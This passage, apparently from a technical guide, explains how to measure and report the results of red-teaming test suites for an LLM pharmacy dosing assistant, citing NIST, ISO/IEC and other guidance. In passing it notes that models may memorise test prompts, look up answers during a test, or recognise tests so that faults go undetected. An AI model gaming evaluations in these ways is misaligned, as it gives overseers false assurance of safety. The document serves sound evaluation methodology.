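Once developers have used a suite to train or tune a system, the suite's prompts no longer represent other prompts of the same kind. The system may have learned the answers, or only the style of the questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that either can raise the system's score above what it would achieve on unseen data. A model with internet access may also look up the answers during the test, a risk the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns about in draft guidance (reported in Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*).

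A tester can check for this by writing new prompts in the same classes. Suppose the assistant passes all 300 old prompts but fails nine of 300 new ones. If both sets were equally hard for it, all nine failures would fall in the new set only about once in 500 times.

Kaur regards this wear as a structural consequence of publishing test sets, and recommends that independent bodies keep some prompts under controlled access. NIST has begun a similar programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that process both images and text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*).

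### What an update does to earlier passes

A system can change without any change to the owner's code. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists several causes: the provider releases a new model, the developers edit the instructions, or someone updates the documents that the assistant searches. In a regulated product, a large enough shift may require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator.

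Old passes still count for something if the update may have left the tested behaviour alone. Let c be the probability that it changed a class enough to make the old results irrelevant. The probability of a fault is then

(1 − c) × probability after the old passes + c × probability before any testing

For the pharmacy's dosing class, the probability before testing was 10%, and 100 passes lowered it to about 1.5%. If c is 20%, the update raises it to about 3.2%. At the class's weight of 1,000, the remaining risk rises from 14.5 to about 32.

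Extra testing of the old version would not have helped much. Even after 1,000 passes, the update would bring the probability back to 2%, because that 2% comes entirely from the chance that the class has changed. Only runs on the new version can reduce it. The value of c is a judgement, but the owner can base it on how many results changed in a comparison set after earlier updates.

Changes also happen between planned tests. NIST (2026) says that monitoring deployed systems is necessary for tracking drift and unforeseen outputs, but that best practices and validated methods for doing so are still at an early stage.

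### Keeping some prompts and replacing others

The owner can keep a suite useful for longer by dividing it into sets with different uses. For example, the pharmacy might divide 900 dosing questions into three sets of 300.

| Set | Who sees it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Developers and testers | Comparing versions on identical questions |
| Refreshed | Developers and testers, until the next edition replaces it | Finding faults to repair |
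| Held out | Testers only | Deciding whether to release |

If the assistant passes all 300 held-out questions, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. The core and refreshed questions should not count towards this bound, because developers may have tuned the assistant on them. A growing gap between failure rates on the core and held-out sets suggests such tuning.

Held-out questions also become less useful over time, because developers need to see the failures to fix them. After each release decision, the pharmacy can move the held-out questions into the refreshed set, retire the previous refreshed questions and write 300 new ones to hold out. At $5 per question, the new questions cost $1,500 per edition.

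New questions should be divided among the classes in the same proportions as the old ones, since a different mix would change the score even if the assistant stayed the same. To check that a new edition is not easier, the tester can run the same version of the assistant on both editions.

### What a report should contain

Kaur's template for reporting a clean red-teaming result has 22 fields, and most of them are for figures a laboratory already has when it runs the evaluation. The table gives a shorter list, filled in for a suite of 400 dosing questions. It adds the judge's errors, which have no field in the template.

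| Item | The pharmacy's entry |
|---|---|
| Trial | One dosing question, drawn at random from the dosing class |
| Stopping rule | 400 questions, fixed before the first run |
| Counts | 0 of 400 questions failed (0 of 800 runs) |
| Repeats | Two runs per question |
| Correlation between repeats | Not measurable without failures, so assumed to be 1 |
| 95% upper bound | 0.75% of questions |
| Judge's errors | Missed 3 of 60 known wrong doses, which raises the bound to 0.79% |
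| Known-fault check | The suite found a dosing fault in an earlier version in 18 of 20 executions |

The last entry shows whether the suite can find a known fault. Laboratories often build models with a known harmful capability and could use them to check red-teaming in the same way, but Kaur says that almost none report how often their procedure succeeds against these models. Without that figure, a clean result is hard to interpret, because a procedure that can't find faults would also produce one.

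If a suite has a 90% detection rate and a sound assistant always passes, a clean result divides the odds of a similar fault by ten. If acceptable systems sometimes fail the suite, the report also needs their failure rate. A detection rate measured on an earlier version may be too high for the new one if only the new version recognises tests.

Kaur also proposes that laboratories register their harm categories, sampling plan and decision criteria before they decide whether to deploy, and then report the claim the evidence supports instead of the bare result. The pharmacy would write that the system gives dangerous answers to "fewer than 0.8% of dosing questions like these" rather than "we observed no dangerous answers".

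Published reports fall far short of this list. Kaur's review found that they seldom give exact counts of both failures and trials. Without both counts, a reader cannot calculate even the simplest bound.

### What standards and official guidance ask for

ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (TS 42119-2, November 2025) is a technical specification that applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI. Testers identify the risks of a system and of its development and maintenance, then use them to choose suitable tests. The specification incorporates requirements from the older standards on test processes and documentation, and has sections on coverage measures and an example risk assessment. Other parts of the 42119 series cover red-teaming and generative systems that turn text prompts into text.

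NIST's main guidance on testing language models is still a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it in January 2026 as AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for defining and running evaluations and reporting the results. According to Smith, evaluators following the draft should give confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark measures. The draft also suggests reporting results for individual items as well as totals, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

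The NIST AI 800-2 draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models with five runs per task and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Five runs can show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time, but they cannot rule out rare failures. The researchers also ask for reports to include worst cases and the distribution of severity.

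A companion document, AI 800-3, covers the statistics. In it, NIST estimates how well AI models would do on questions beyond those in the benchmark, using a statistical model that separates question difficulty from other variation. Such an estimate supports a claim about all prompts of the kind tested, rather than only the tested prompts. NIST applied the method to 22 AI models and three benchmarks.

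The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the NIST draft. It asks evaluators to check that a benchmark has enough items for its purpose and to validate automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. Its guidance excludes red-teaming and evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and it leaves most questions about agents to other documents.

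NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) has a wider scope. It describes a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments of any AI system, including agents. It is a second draft, and public comments on it closed on October 6, 2026. The owner of a fixed red-teaming suite could use this method to plan an assessment and the ISO/IEC part on red-teaming to conduct it. The parts of AI 800-2 on uncertainty and item-level results would apply to the assessment report with little change.
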